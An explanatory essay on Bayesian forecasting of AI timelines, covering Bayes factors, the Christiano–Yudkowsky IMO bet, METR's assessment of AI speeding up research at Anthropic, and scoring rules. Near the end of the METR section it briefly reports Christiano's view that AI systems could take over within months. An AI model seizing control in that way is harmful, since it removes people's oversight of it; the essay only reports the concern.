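A forecast can win such a comparison and still be poor. *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (2019) shows that a hypothesis can beat its rival by a large factor even when both fit the data badly and a third, which nobody considered, fits far better. In the table above, for example, after a result of 1, the concentrated prior beats the prior with a standard deviation of 100 by a factor of six but loses to the one with a standard deviation of 1 by a factor of ten.

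A forecaster can check for this problem without knowing what the third hypothesis is. In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed calculating the probability, under the forecaster's prior, of a result at least as improbable as the one observed, which is now called a prior predictive check. For a result of 1, this probability is 0.55% under the concentrated prior, which suggests that something is wrong with the prior or the measurement, and 34% under the diffuse prior.

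The check doesn't penalize vagueness. With a standard deviation of 100, the chance is 99%, so the vaguest forecaster passes most easily. The check can show that a forecaster has missed something, but she needs Bayes factors to choose between specific alternatives.

After failing the check, the concentrated forecaster should ask what weight a wider prior deserved before the result came in. If she thinks a prior with a standard deviation of 1 deserved 10%, her estimate should be 0.63, as for the mixture in the earlier table. If she instead switched entirely to the wider prior and updated again on the same measurement, she would get 0.92, but she would be using the result twice, once to choose her prior and once to revise it. The weight is hard to judge in hindsight, which is a good reason to settle it in advance.

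### Keeping something in reserve

The mixture works because it keeps some probability on the main view being wrong, and how much it keeps matters a great deal. Suppose one hypothesis says AI progress will be fast and another says it will be slow. We then observe a result that had a 50% chance if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow, which gives a Bayes factor of 10 in favor of fast progress.

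A forecaster who gave fast progress a 20% probability had prior odds of 1 to 4. The result has a Bayes factor of 10, so her odds rise to 10 to 4, or 71%. A colleague who gave it 2% had prior odds of 1 to 49, and his probability rises to only 17%. The result surprised him more (4.1 bits of surprisal, against 2.8 for her), but he still thinks fast progress is unlikely. He would have needed a Bayes factor of more than 120 to reach 71%. If he had given fast progress zero probability, no evidence could have changed his mind.

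If progress proves to be slow, her larger reserve raises her surprisal only slightly, to 0.32 bits compared with his 0.03. If progress proves to be fast, her surprisal is 2.3 bits and his is 5.6. But she can't reserve 20% for every strange possibility, because five such reserves would use up all her probability.

Christiano raised this problem about his own forecasts in 2021. He gave about 30% to a fast takeoff, in which the world economy doubles in one year before it has completed a doubling in four years, and perhaps 10–20% to Yudkowsky's more extreme picture. When a critic asked why he was so confident, he answered that he also had to allow for other odd possibilities, such as AI never causing an economic explosion. He doubted that he could fit them all in without giving each a fairly low probability.

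The reserved probability also needs to go to hypotheses that make predictions. If the 20% goes to "something I haven't thought of", the forecaster can't say how probable a particular result was on that hypothesis, so she can't calculate how much the result should raise its probability.

### Smooth trends against frequent jumps

In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find out where their views of AI led to different predictions. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress on things that many people were working hard to improve. He thought extremely powerful AI would follow slightly weaker AI that was already changing the economy. He accepted that new ideas sometimes transform small fields, but thought the more money and people a field attracts, the less any single idea matters.

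Yudkowsky thought that trends sometimes continue and sometimes break, and that nobody can say much about when they will do either. He compared AGI to the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Historians can fit the aeroplane into a smooth story about travel, but people at the time saw that earlier machines didn't fly and this one did. An underlying score might improve steadily while the abilities people care about appear suddenly. He argued that someone can always find a smooth curve afterwards, but that this doesn't help much with forecasting.

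They agreed that extending straight lines on graphs often predicts the next year or two well, so they had trouble finding anything to bet on. They also disagreed about who should make the predictions.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky should put forecasts on record. Yudkowsky had said that people who expected smooth progress kept getting surprised, for example by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and by GPT-3. Christiano argued that if this was true, Yudkowsky should be able to name questions on which he would make the better forecast. Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity and suggested several, including how often measurable trends would break and how much investment in AI would grow. He thought that without recorded forecasts, both of them would say in five years that events had confirmed their own view.

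Yudkowsky thought that whoever finds the world more orderly should make the predictions. When he said that a dramatic result next year wouldn't surprise him, he was expressing ignorance, and he saw no reason why ignorance should produce bold forecasts. He argued that if Christiano knew progress would stay within a narrow range, Christiano could publish a list of what would and wouldn't happen and earn credit for it without an opponent. Christiano replied that his predictions all seemed boring to him, and that he didn't know how to judge a forecaster except by comparison with another.

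Yudkowsky is right that someone with a diffuse view can't be expected to say which surprise will happen, but they can still say how often surprises of a certain kind should happen. "I wouldn't be surprised" is too vague for this, since it could mean 2% or 40%. Christiano's answer to the hindsight point is also persuasive. If nobody can tell in advance which measures will be smooth, many of the trend lines Christiano names in advance should break, and Yudkowsky could bet on that without picking a particular one.

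Christiano sketched a test of this sort. He and Yudkowsky would pick five dramatic events, each with a 5% chance according to Christiano and 20% according to Yudkowsky, and count how many happened. The events in the table are assumed to be independent.

| Events that happen | Chance on Christiano's view | Chance on Yudkowsky's view | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 33% | 2.4 for Christiano |
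| Exactly one | 20% | 41% | 2.0 for Yudkowsky |
| Exactly two | 2% | 20% | 10 for Yudkowsky |
| Three or more | 0.1% | 6% | 50 for Yudkowsky |

As with the two normal priors, the narrower view can gain only a little from one test, while the broader view can gain a lot. Even if Yudkowsky's 20% is right, there is a one in three chance that none of the five events happens, which would favour Christiano. A longer list may also be inconclusive. If two of 20 events happen, the Bayes factor is only 1.4 in Christiano's favour, because that 10% rate lies between their two forecasts.

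Events in AI aren't independent, which weakens the test further. One new method could bring about several at once, and a slump in funding could prevent them all. If the five events would always happen together or not at all, they count as one event, and seeing none of them favours Christiano by a factor of only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2.

The dispute over AlphaGo shows why recorded forecasts matter. Yudkowsky remembered superforecasters giving the program a 20% chance against Lee Sedol. A reader checked and found that forecasters on the website Good Judgment Open had put it at 65% the day before the first game. AlphaGo may still have been a jump by earlier standards, because in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had estimated that Go programs might need another decade to reach that level at their existing rate of improvement. But Yudkowsky's evidence that the superforecasters had been surprised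 was largely the 20% figure, which he seems to have misremembered.

### An Olympiad gold medal

The conversations did produce one clear forecast, about whether an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025. The system had to be built before the contest. The IMO is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, who try to solve six very hard problems over two days.

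Christiano first put the probability below 4%. He then went through the previous ten contests, imagining how a very good theorem-proving program would do on each, and found that solving four problems was enough for gold more often than he had remembered. He raised his estimate to 8%. Yudkowsky had heard that the Metaculus forecast on a similar question was about 8%, and said his own was at least 16%.

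In February 2022 Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and said how he would revise his views if he lost. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also said that a gold medal would be evidence that his error bars were generally too narrow.

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the model in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and how the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that Google DeepMind announced its own gold the following Monday. Some people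 questioned whether OpenAI's result met every condition of the forecast, but a prediction market on the question eventually resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

Christiano gave an AI gold medal a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky gave it 16%, so the medal had a surprisal of 3.6 bits on Christiano's forecast and 2.6 bits on Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky therefore gained 1 bit on Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, on Yudkowsky. Someone who had trusted the two equally and judged them on this question alone would now put two thirds of their trust in Yudkowsky.

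The one-bit difference depends entirely on the probabilities they gave. If Christiano had stayed at 4%, he would have lost 2 bits, so looking through the old contests halved his loss. If Yudkowsky had said 50%, he would have gained 2.6 bits from a gold medal and lost 0.9 bits without one. Christiano had invited Yudkowsky beforehand to raise his probability if he wanted more credit for being right.

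Even a factor of two may be too large. One commenter thought that a win for Yudkowsky should count for a factor of about 1.05, because neither man had worked very hard on the question. Christiano mostly agreed. People want to know whose general picture of AI is better, and a few hours' guesses about a mathematics contest are an imperfect test of that. Christiano had also pointed out that theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and little money in it, and his theory allows for jumps in fields like that.

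The revisions Christiano promised were modest for such an unlikely event. Going from 25% to 40% takes a Bayes factor of 2, so he thought a gold medal was about twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. Since he gave gold an 8% chance overall, its probability was 12.8% in the first case and 6.4% in the second. The event was improbable in both cases, so 3.6 bits of surprisal gave only 1 bit of evidence. To be consistent, he also had to lower his 25% slightly, to 23.7%, if no AI won gold.

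Christiano's other forecasts from the same conversations are harder to grade. He expected spending on AI to keep growing quickly and thought Yudkowsky was underconfident about this. Investment has since become enormous, which fits Christiano's picture of large economic effects before the most powerful systems arrive. But Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it, so we can't calculate how many bits of evidence it provides. An onlooker who started at even odds would need seven results as informative as the gold medal, all favouring the same person, to become 99% confident in him.

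## Revising a forecast: one improbable observation, and a run of revisions

The Olympiad gold medal was only loose evidence about transformative AI. In November 2026 METR published much more direct evidence, an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research inside a leading company. A speed-up that large had been very unlikely under the AI Futures Project's model. Five days after METR's estimate came out, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027.

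### What METR found at Anthropic

Four METR researchers examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They studied computing power, staffing and internal test scores, including those of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it.

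The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The 1.9 is a ratio of two slopes, so an error in the earlier slope matters as much as an error in the later one. METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% faster than the measured one, the ratio falls to about 1.6.

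The choice of method adds uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work.

METR also included newer, unreleased models, so its speed-up figure was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October.

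Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers do. AI still mostly assists Anthropic's researchers instead of doing research alone. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of possible obstacles changed several times during the project.

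Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

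Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. One of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR takes no money from AI companies, and nothing suggests that the offer affected the result, but readers who can't see the evidence have more reason to care about possible conflicts of interest.

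The same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### From a speed-up to a date

Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. One simple way to get that number is to take 80% of the extra speed in the index:

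1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

This is the speed-up in overall progress, which is much harder to achieve than a 1.7-fold gain in employees' productivity, because research also needs computing power for experiments and more productive staff don't create any. If progress grew with the square root of labour, for example, researchers would have to become 2.9 times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

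The group had published its previous forecasts less than three months earlier. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, which produced the most aggressive forecast, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026, a surprisal of more than 4.6 bits. The group calculated that the speed-up was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

To turn the surprise into a new date, the forecasters kept the model and its inputs but discarded the simulations that didn't fit METR's result:

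1. Draw a set of inputs at random from the forecaster's distributions and simulate a future with them.
2. Record how much AI is speeding up progress in that simulation in November 2026.
3. Repeat this many times and keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up.
4. Find the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in each one that remains.

This is called conditioning a simulation. Out of 10,000 simulations run with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 would have a speed-up of 1.7 or more, and the new forecast comes from the ones close to 1.7. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those close to 1.7 is February 2027.

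The date is so early partly because AI already has good research taste in most of those simulations. In the median case, by September 2026 it chooses and interprets experiments as well as a median human researcher does. In the model, AI also speeds up research further as it improves.

The forecasters then added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026. This moved the dates later, because most of the simulations that reached 1.7 in November had been accelerating faster than this condition implies. If a simulation goes from 1.1 in May to 1.7 in November, the part above 1 grows sevenfold, doubling about every two months. If it starts from 1.2 instead, that part grows 3.5-fold, doubling about every three months, and the simulation will improve more slowly after November.

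The group also tried several simpler methods, most of which ignore any further acceleration.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertain inputs |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
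| Extend the growing benefit from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was helping a year ago |
| Davidson's toy model of an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The rough agreement among the dates is weaker evidence than it seems. Several of the methods use Anthropic's own measurements or its staff's reports, so a mistake in those sources could move several dates the same way. The date from Davidson's toy model also assumes that better software alone can produce an intelligence explosion.

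The forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and in August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one before 2029. They call METR's report the largest single influence on the change.

### When the model was wrong

Conditioning on a surprising result selects the simulations that best fit it within the existing model. But a result that had less than a 4% probability under the model is also a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in both its inputs and its structure, and reached no strong conclusion. The first possible mistake they list concerns coding by AI that falls just short of the Automated Coder.

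In December 2025 the group moved its forecast date about two years later by assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding. If AI that almost automates coding in fact helps a lot, a 1.7-fold speed-up doesn't require AI to have good research taste yet, and the Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive later than the new date of February 2027. The conditioned model can't weight this possibility properly, because in it the speed-up can only come from the routes it already contains.

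Even a forecast of February 2027 could be too late if research taste is improving faster than any of the model's inputs allow. The group's simpler methods are useful here because they depend on fewer of the model's assumptions. Most of them give dates in the second half of 2027.

### People who were less surprised

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that neither the doubling nor AI's large share in it surprised him. He changed his forecast only slightly because he had already made the major changes, and he was surprised that others hadn't. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, although Anthropic had already put it at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report.

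In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, since the companies had been saying publicly that their internal progress was very fast. He puts the chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 at slightly less than even, so forecasters who were more surprised than he was now expect it sooner than he does. He worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default when it is only a real possibility.

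It is hard to tell how much credit he deserves for not being surprised, because comparing him with Kokotajlo would require knowing what probability he gave in August to a result like METR's. But he is right that part of the news was already public. A forecaster who moved her date after reading Anthropic's estimate of 1.5 should not count the same evidence again when METR's report repeats it with newer models.

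Christiano, who defended smooth progress against Yudkowsky in 2021 and now sits on OpenAI's board, also became much more alarmed. According to Mowshowitz, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel after the report that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, and he called for a pause. But Mother Jones reports that most people who worry about such disasters expect them to be a few years away.

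Later in November, OpenAI released research on how AI was affecting its own progress. It published richer data than METR could, and on a measure similar to METR's it found only a small increase in speed. OpenAI's researchers still considered AI's help valuable, and many employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. The companies' results may differ because one company is ahead of the other, or because one of the estimates is wrong.

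### Allowing for a noisy measurement

Keeping only the simulations that match 1.7 treats METR's estimate as exact. Lifland and colleagues quote METR's range of 1.3 to 3 and make their conclusion conditional on METR being right, but the filtered medians use the single values 1.7 and 1.2. If 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, which is itself very uncertain, METR's full range implies an AI-caused speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.6.

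Exact matching gives each simulation a likelihood of 1 or 0, which follows from Bayes' rule if the measurement is never wrong. If the measurement is noisy, a simulation that doesn't match should lose weight in proportion to how improbable the reported result would be in that simulation, and most simulations should keep some weight.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI's effect on research will probably grow slowly, with smaller chances of medium or fast growth. She is certain to see a report like METR's if growth is fast, and gives such a report a 10% chance if growth is slow, perhaps because METR used an unrepresentative set of tests or attributed too much of the speed-up to AI.

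| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the report | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Chance of such a report | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Product of the two | 8% | 4.8% | 4% |
| Probability after the report | 48% | 29% | 24% |

The products add up to 16.8%, and dividing each by that total gives the last row. The fast hypothesis rises sixfold, from 4% to 24%, while exact filtering would raise it to 100%.

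The effect on the date can be just as large. Suppose the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 is 5% if AI's effect is slow, 30% if it is medium and 90% if it is fast. Her overall estimate was about 12% before the report and is 32% after it. If she discarded every hypothesis except the fast one, her estimate would be 90%.

The answer depends on how reliable she thinks the report is. If she gave the report a 2% chance on the slow hypothesis and 10% on the medium one, the probability of the fast hypothesis would rise to 56%. METR's access to non-public evidence is a reason to lower those chances, while the range from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods is a reason to raise them.

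Her starting point also matters, because the 4% came from a model. If she already suspected that the model was missing something, she should have given fast progress more than 4%. Had she started with 70%, 15% and 15% on the three hypotheses, the likelihoods in the table would put fast progress at 57% after the report. So although allowing for noise makes the revision smaller, allowing for mistakes in the old model can make it larger again. The AI Futures Project's final forecast might be reasonable even though the filter by itself overshoots.

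OpenAI's result can go into the same calculation. Suppose the hypotheses describe leading companies in general, and a finding like OpenAI's has a 50% chance if AI's effect is slow, 40% if it is medium and 20% if it is fast. The fast hypothesis then falls from 24% to 12%. A forecaster who had discarded the other two hypotheses after METR's report would have to keep the fast one at 100%.

### Which revisions a forecaster can foresee

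The AI Futures Project and the forecasters on Metaculus have both moved their dates several times. Depending on what they are forecasting, people who keep moving their dates in one direction may be making a mistake, because they should have seen the next move coming.

For a fixed yes-or-no question, such as whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2036, a coherent forecaster can't expect to move in a known direction. Her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. If E is something she may observe and H is the event in the question:

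P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Suppose a forecaster gives a hypothesis a probability of 30% and sees a 25% chance of a test result that would raise it to 60%. If the result doesn't come, she has to move down to 20%, because 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. She is three times as likely to move down as up, but the upward move would be three times as large, so her expected change is zero. If she expected her probability next month to average 40%, it should already be 40%.

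The rule concerns what she can predict from her own beliefs. A better-informed colleague may be able to predict her revisions even if both of them are coherent. For example, an Anthropic researcher who had seen the company's internal data in October could have guessed which way outside forecasters would revise in response to METR's report.

Median dates don't follow the same rule. A forecaster who is certain of a constant 10% annual hazard rate knows that a year from now, her median will most likely have moved a year later. Her average date does follow the rule, because the calculation includes the chance that AGI arrives during that year. If arrivals come at the end of a year, her average wait is ten years. In a year, she will either expect AGI 11 years from today (a 90% chance) or have seen it arrive after one year (a 10% chance), and these still average to ten years.

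A median can drift predictably even when no time passes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to AGI in 2030 and a 40% chance to AGI in 2060. Her median is 2030. She will soon learn from an experiment which year is right, and her median will become that year. The probability-weighted average of her possible new medians is 2042, so she expects her median to move 12 years later. If the chances were the other way round, her median would be 2060 and she would expect it to move 12 years earlier. In both cases she expects no change, on average, in her probability of AGI in 2030.

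### How much movement is too much

A forecaster may have no predictable drift and still change her mind too often. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out how much a coherent forecaster should move on a yes-or-no question. They measure movement by the sum of squared changes in her probability, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster:

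expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

This follows from the rule against drift. Let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's. Under that rule q equals p on average, so the expected squared change is the average of q² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty is (p − p²) minus the average of (q − q²), which is the same amount. Adding up the steps gives the result for any number of revisions.

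Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and is equally likely to move next to 80% or 20%. Her squared change is 0.3² = 0.09 either way, and her uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16. If she is at 80% when the answer arrives, she moves to 100% four times in five and to 0% otherwise. Her expected squared change is then 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which equals her remaining uncertainty.

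Suppose another forecaster goes from 30% to 60% and back to 30%, then does the same again. Her movement is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, but she is as uncertain as when she started. A coherent forecaster who starts at 30% should average a total movement of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 by the time the answer arrives. If the first forecaster's estimates swing like this on many questions, she is probably overreacting to news. A forecaster who underreacts tends to move too little for the certainty she gains.

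The result is about averages, so a single question rarely proves anything. Movement can't be negative and should average 0.21, so a coherent forecaster could in principle have as much as a 58% chance (0.21/0.36) of reaching 0.36. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to large sets of forecasts and found that individual forecasters in a geopolitical tournament moved too much.

### Carlsmith on predictable updating

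The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a different failure in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). People can accept an argument about advanced AI in the abstract without feeling that it describes anything real. When a capable system appears, they become much more worried, even if it does roughly what they expected. Carlsmith noticed this in himself when he saw the language models of early 2023.

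He thinks people should try to correct for this in advance. Imagine someone who gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance. She is also 80% sure that within 20 years she will see AI systems far better than people at science, and admits that seeing them would raise her estimate to 25%. Her estimate today should then be at least 0.8 × 25%, or 20%. Because her three numbers are inconsistent, she has to raise the 1%, decide that such systems wouldn't justify 25%, or decide that they are much less likely than she said.

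The same reasoning limits how often a low probability can become a high one. If a coherent forecaster starts at p, the chance that she ever reaches a higher value q is at most p/q. Someone at 1% has at most a 4% chance of ever reaching 25%, and at most 2% of reaching 50%. Someone at a low probability, such as 5%, thinks the event probably won't happen, so she should expect evidence to lower her estimate in most futures and raise it a lot in a few.

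Under Carlsmith's argument, a forecaster has to ask which of her future beliefs she would endorse, and then make her present probability agree with them. She doesn't have to adopt the most frightened view she can imagine holding, because that fear may be an overreaction. Mowshowitz's question about what people expected METR to find is a version of this test. Anyone who thought in September that an outside investigation would probably confirm Anthropic's account should have made most of the resulting update to her forecast then.

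### Metaculus since 2020

In 2020, Metaculus opened a question about when the first general AI system would arrive, and forecasts that year put AGI about 50 years away. By December 2024 the median had moved to 2031. Much of the change came in 2022 and early 2023, when language models improved quickly and ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. In July 2026 the median was October 2032.

Between 2020 and 2024, the median forecast for AGI moved roughly 40 years earlier, even though years without AGI push a median later. Coherent forecasters could still have made this revision. In 2020 they may have divided their probability between theories on which AGI was near and theories on which it was very far away, with slightly more on the second kind. Fairly modest evidence could then have moved the median by decades, as in the example with 2030 and 2060.

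It is fairer to compare the forecasts on a fixed question. Suppose the 2020 forecast gave a 15% chance of AGI by the end of 2032. The July 2026 forecast, with a median of October 2032, gives slightly more than 50%. A coherent forecaster starting at 15% has at most a 30% chance of ever reaching 50%, so the rise would be mildly surprising, but far less damning than a 40-year error sounds.

The steadiness of the fall is more suspicious than its size. If this year's move helps predict next year's, forecasters are reacting too slowly. That could happen on Metaculus because people leave old forecasts in place and revise them months after the news, although the site gives older forecasts less weight. The crowd also changed as AI became famous, and a new forecaster who expects an earlier date moves the median even if nobody revises a forecast. The rule against predictable drift applies to one person's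 beliefs, so a changing crowd can break it even if every forecaster is coherent.

Carlsmith's explanation probably accounts for some of the fall too. In 2020 many people could have said that a machine able to hold a conversation and pass professional exams would make them expect AGI much sooner. Those who also expected such a machine within a few years had a reason to move their dates before it arrived. We can't tell from the record how many did expect it. In the year and a half since late 2024, the median has moved slightly later, so anyone who had expected the earlier fall to continue would have been wrong.

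### Later, then earlier

Kokotajlo's dates have moved both earlier and later. When work on *AI 2027* began in the summer of 2024, his median for the intelligence explosion was 2027, and Astral Codex Ten notes that it had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. The table continues with the Superhuman AI Researcher, a nearby but different milestone.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
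|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2031 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier in an April 2026 update subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August, Lifland and colleagues reported only slightly earlier dates and said that better methods had made them somewhat more confident. METR published its report less than three months later. The new methods may well have been better, but they hadn't captured how much AI was already helping at Anthropic.

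In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt similarly lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because he had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible and it hadn't happened. The steady growth in time horizons made him trust the trend more, which gave him a reason to raise his probability for 2033 at the same time, but he thought the disappointing evidence outweighed that reason.

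In 2026 he revised his forecast back towards faster progress. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he had expected AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now puts it at about 20 times, and possibly well over 100. But on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, he thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. So he was surprised mostly by progress on one kind of work, though he also concluded that AI was becoming useful for research at a lower level of ability than he had thought.

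These reversals don't show a predictable drift. Someone who expected in December 2025 that Kokotajlo would keep moving his forecast later would have been wrong about his next three revisions. All three, made in 2026, moved the forecast earlier, but three revisions in the same direction happen fairly often by chance, and the third followed an observation to which his model had given a probability of less than 4%.

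The movement test is less favourable, though it needs probabilities that the medians alone don't give. Suppose Kokotajlo's chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2028 went from 50% to 40%, 15%, 30% and 60% over the five forecasts in the table. His squared changes add up to 0.185, while his uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.24. His total movement will be 0.345 if the milestone arrives before 2028 and 0.545 if it doesn't. For a coherent forecaster who starts at 50%, total movement averages 0.25. Both of Kokotajlo's totals are high enough to suggest overreaction, but one question is far too little evidence to establish it, and his real probabilities may have moved less.

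## How forecasts are scored, and how they have done

Nobody can say yet whether Kokotajlo's revisions made his forecast more accurate, because the milestone he is forecasting hasn't arrived. But forecasters have also predicted many nearer events, such as test scores and company revenues, and some of the outcomes are now known. Grading those predictions requires a rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a score.

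### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Squaring the distance between p and x gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100%, she expects a worse score of 0.30. If the score were the plain distance, she would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

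The log score is also proper. It is the surprisal of the outcome, log₂(1/p), where p is now the probability she gave to whatever happened. It separates very confident mistakes that the Brier score treats as nearly equal. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.9998, while their log scores are 6.6 and 13.3 bits. A forecaster who said 0% gets an infinitely bad log score, which no number of good forecasts on other questions can offset.

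### Scoring a forecast of a date

For a distribution over dates, the log score depends only on the density at the date the event happened, not on how close the rest of the probability was to that date. If the event happens in 2031, a forecaster who put all her probability on 2030 scores no better than one who put it all on 2080.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does give credit for near misses:

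CRPS = ∫ [F(t) − 1(t ≥ T)]² dt

F is the forecaster's cumulative curve, T is the date of the event, and 1(t ≥ T) is 1 for dates from T onwards and 0 before. The formula takes the Brier score of her answer to "will it have happened by t?" for every possible date t and adds up the scores, giving a result in years. If she names one exact date with complete certainty, the CRPS is the size of her error, so saying 2029 when the event happens in 2040 gives a score of 11 years.

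Suppose one person's forecast for AGI is a normal curve centred on 2029 with a standard deviation of two years, and another's is centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of 15.

| AGI arrives in | CRPS, 2029 ± 2 | CRPS, 2045 ± 15 | Ratio of densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0.5 years | 9.7 years | 13 in favour of 2029 ± 2 |
| 2040 | 9.9 years | 4.2 years | about 470,000 in favour of 2045 ± 15 |

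On the log score, the narrow forecast scores 3.7 bits better if AGI comes in 2029 and 18.8 bits worse if it comes in 2040. On the CRPS, it scores 9.3 years better in the first case and only 5.7 years worse in the second. Someone who thought these were the only two possible dates would expect the narrow forecast to get the better CRPS if she gave 2029 more than a 38% chance, but the better log score only if she gave it more than an 83% chance. Both rules are proper, so under either one she expects the best score from reporting what she actually believes, but they can rank two forecasts that differ from her beliefs in opposite orders.

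The factor of 470,000 comes from the thin tail of the normal curve. The narrow forecaster could have avoided most of it by putting 10% of her probability on the wide curve. Her score would have been only 0.14 bits worse for 2029, and 15.5 bits better for 2040.

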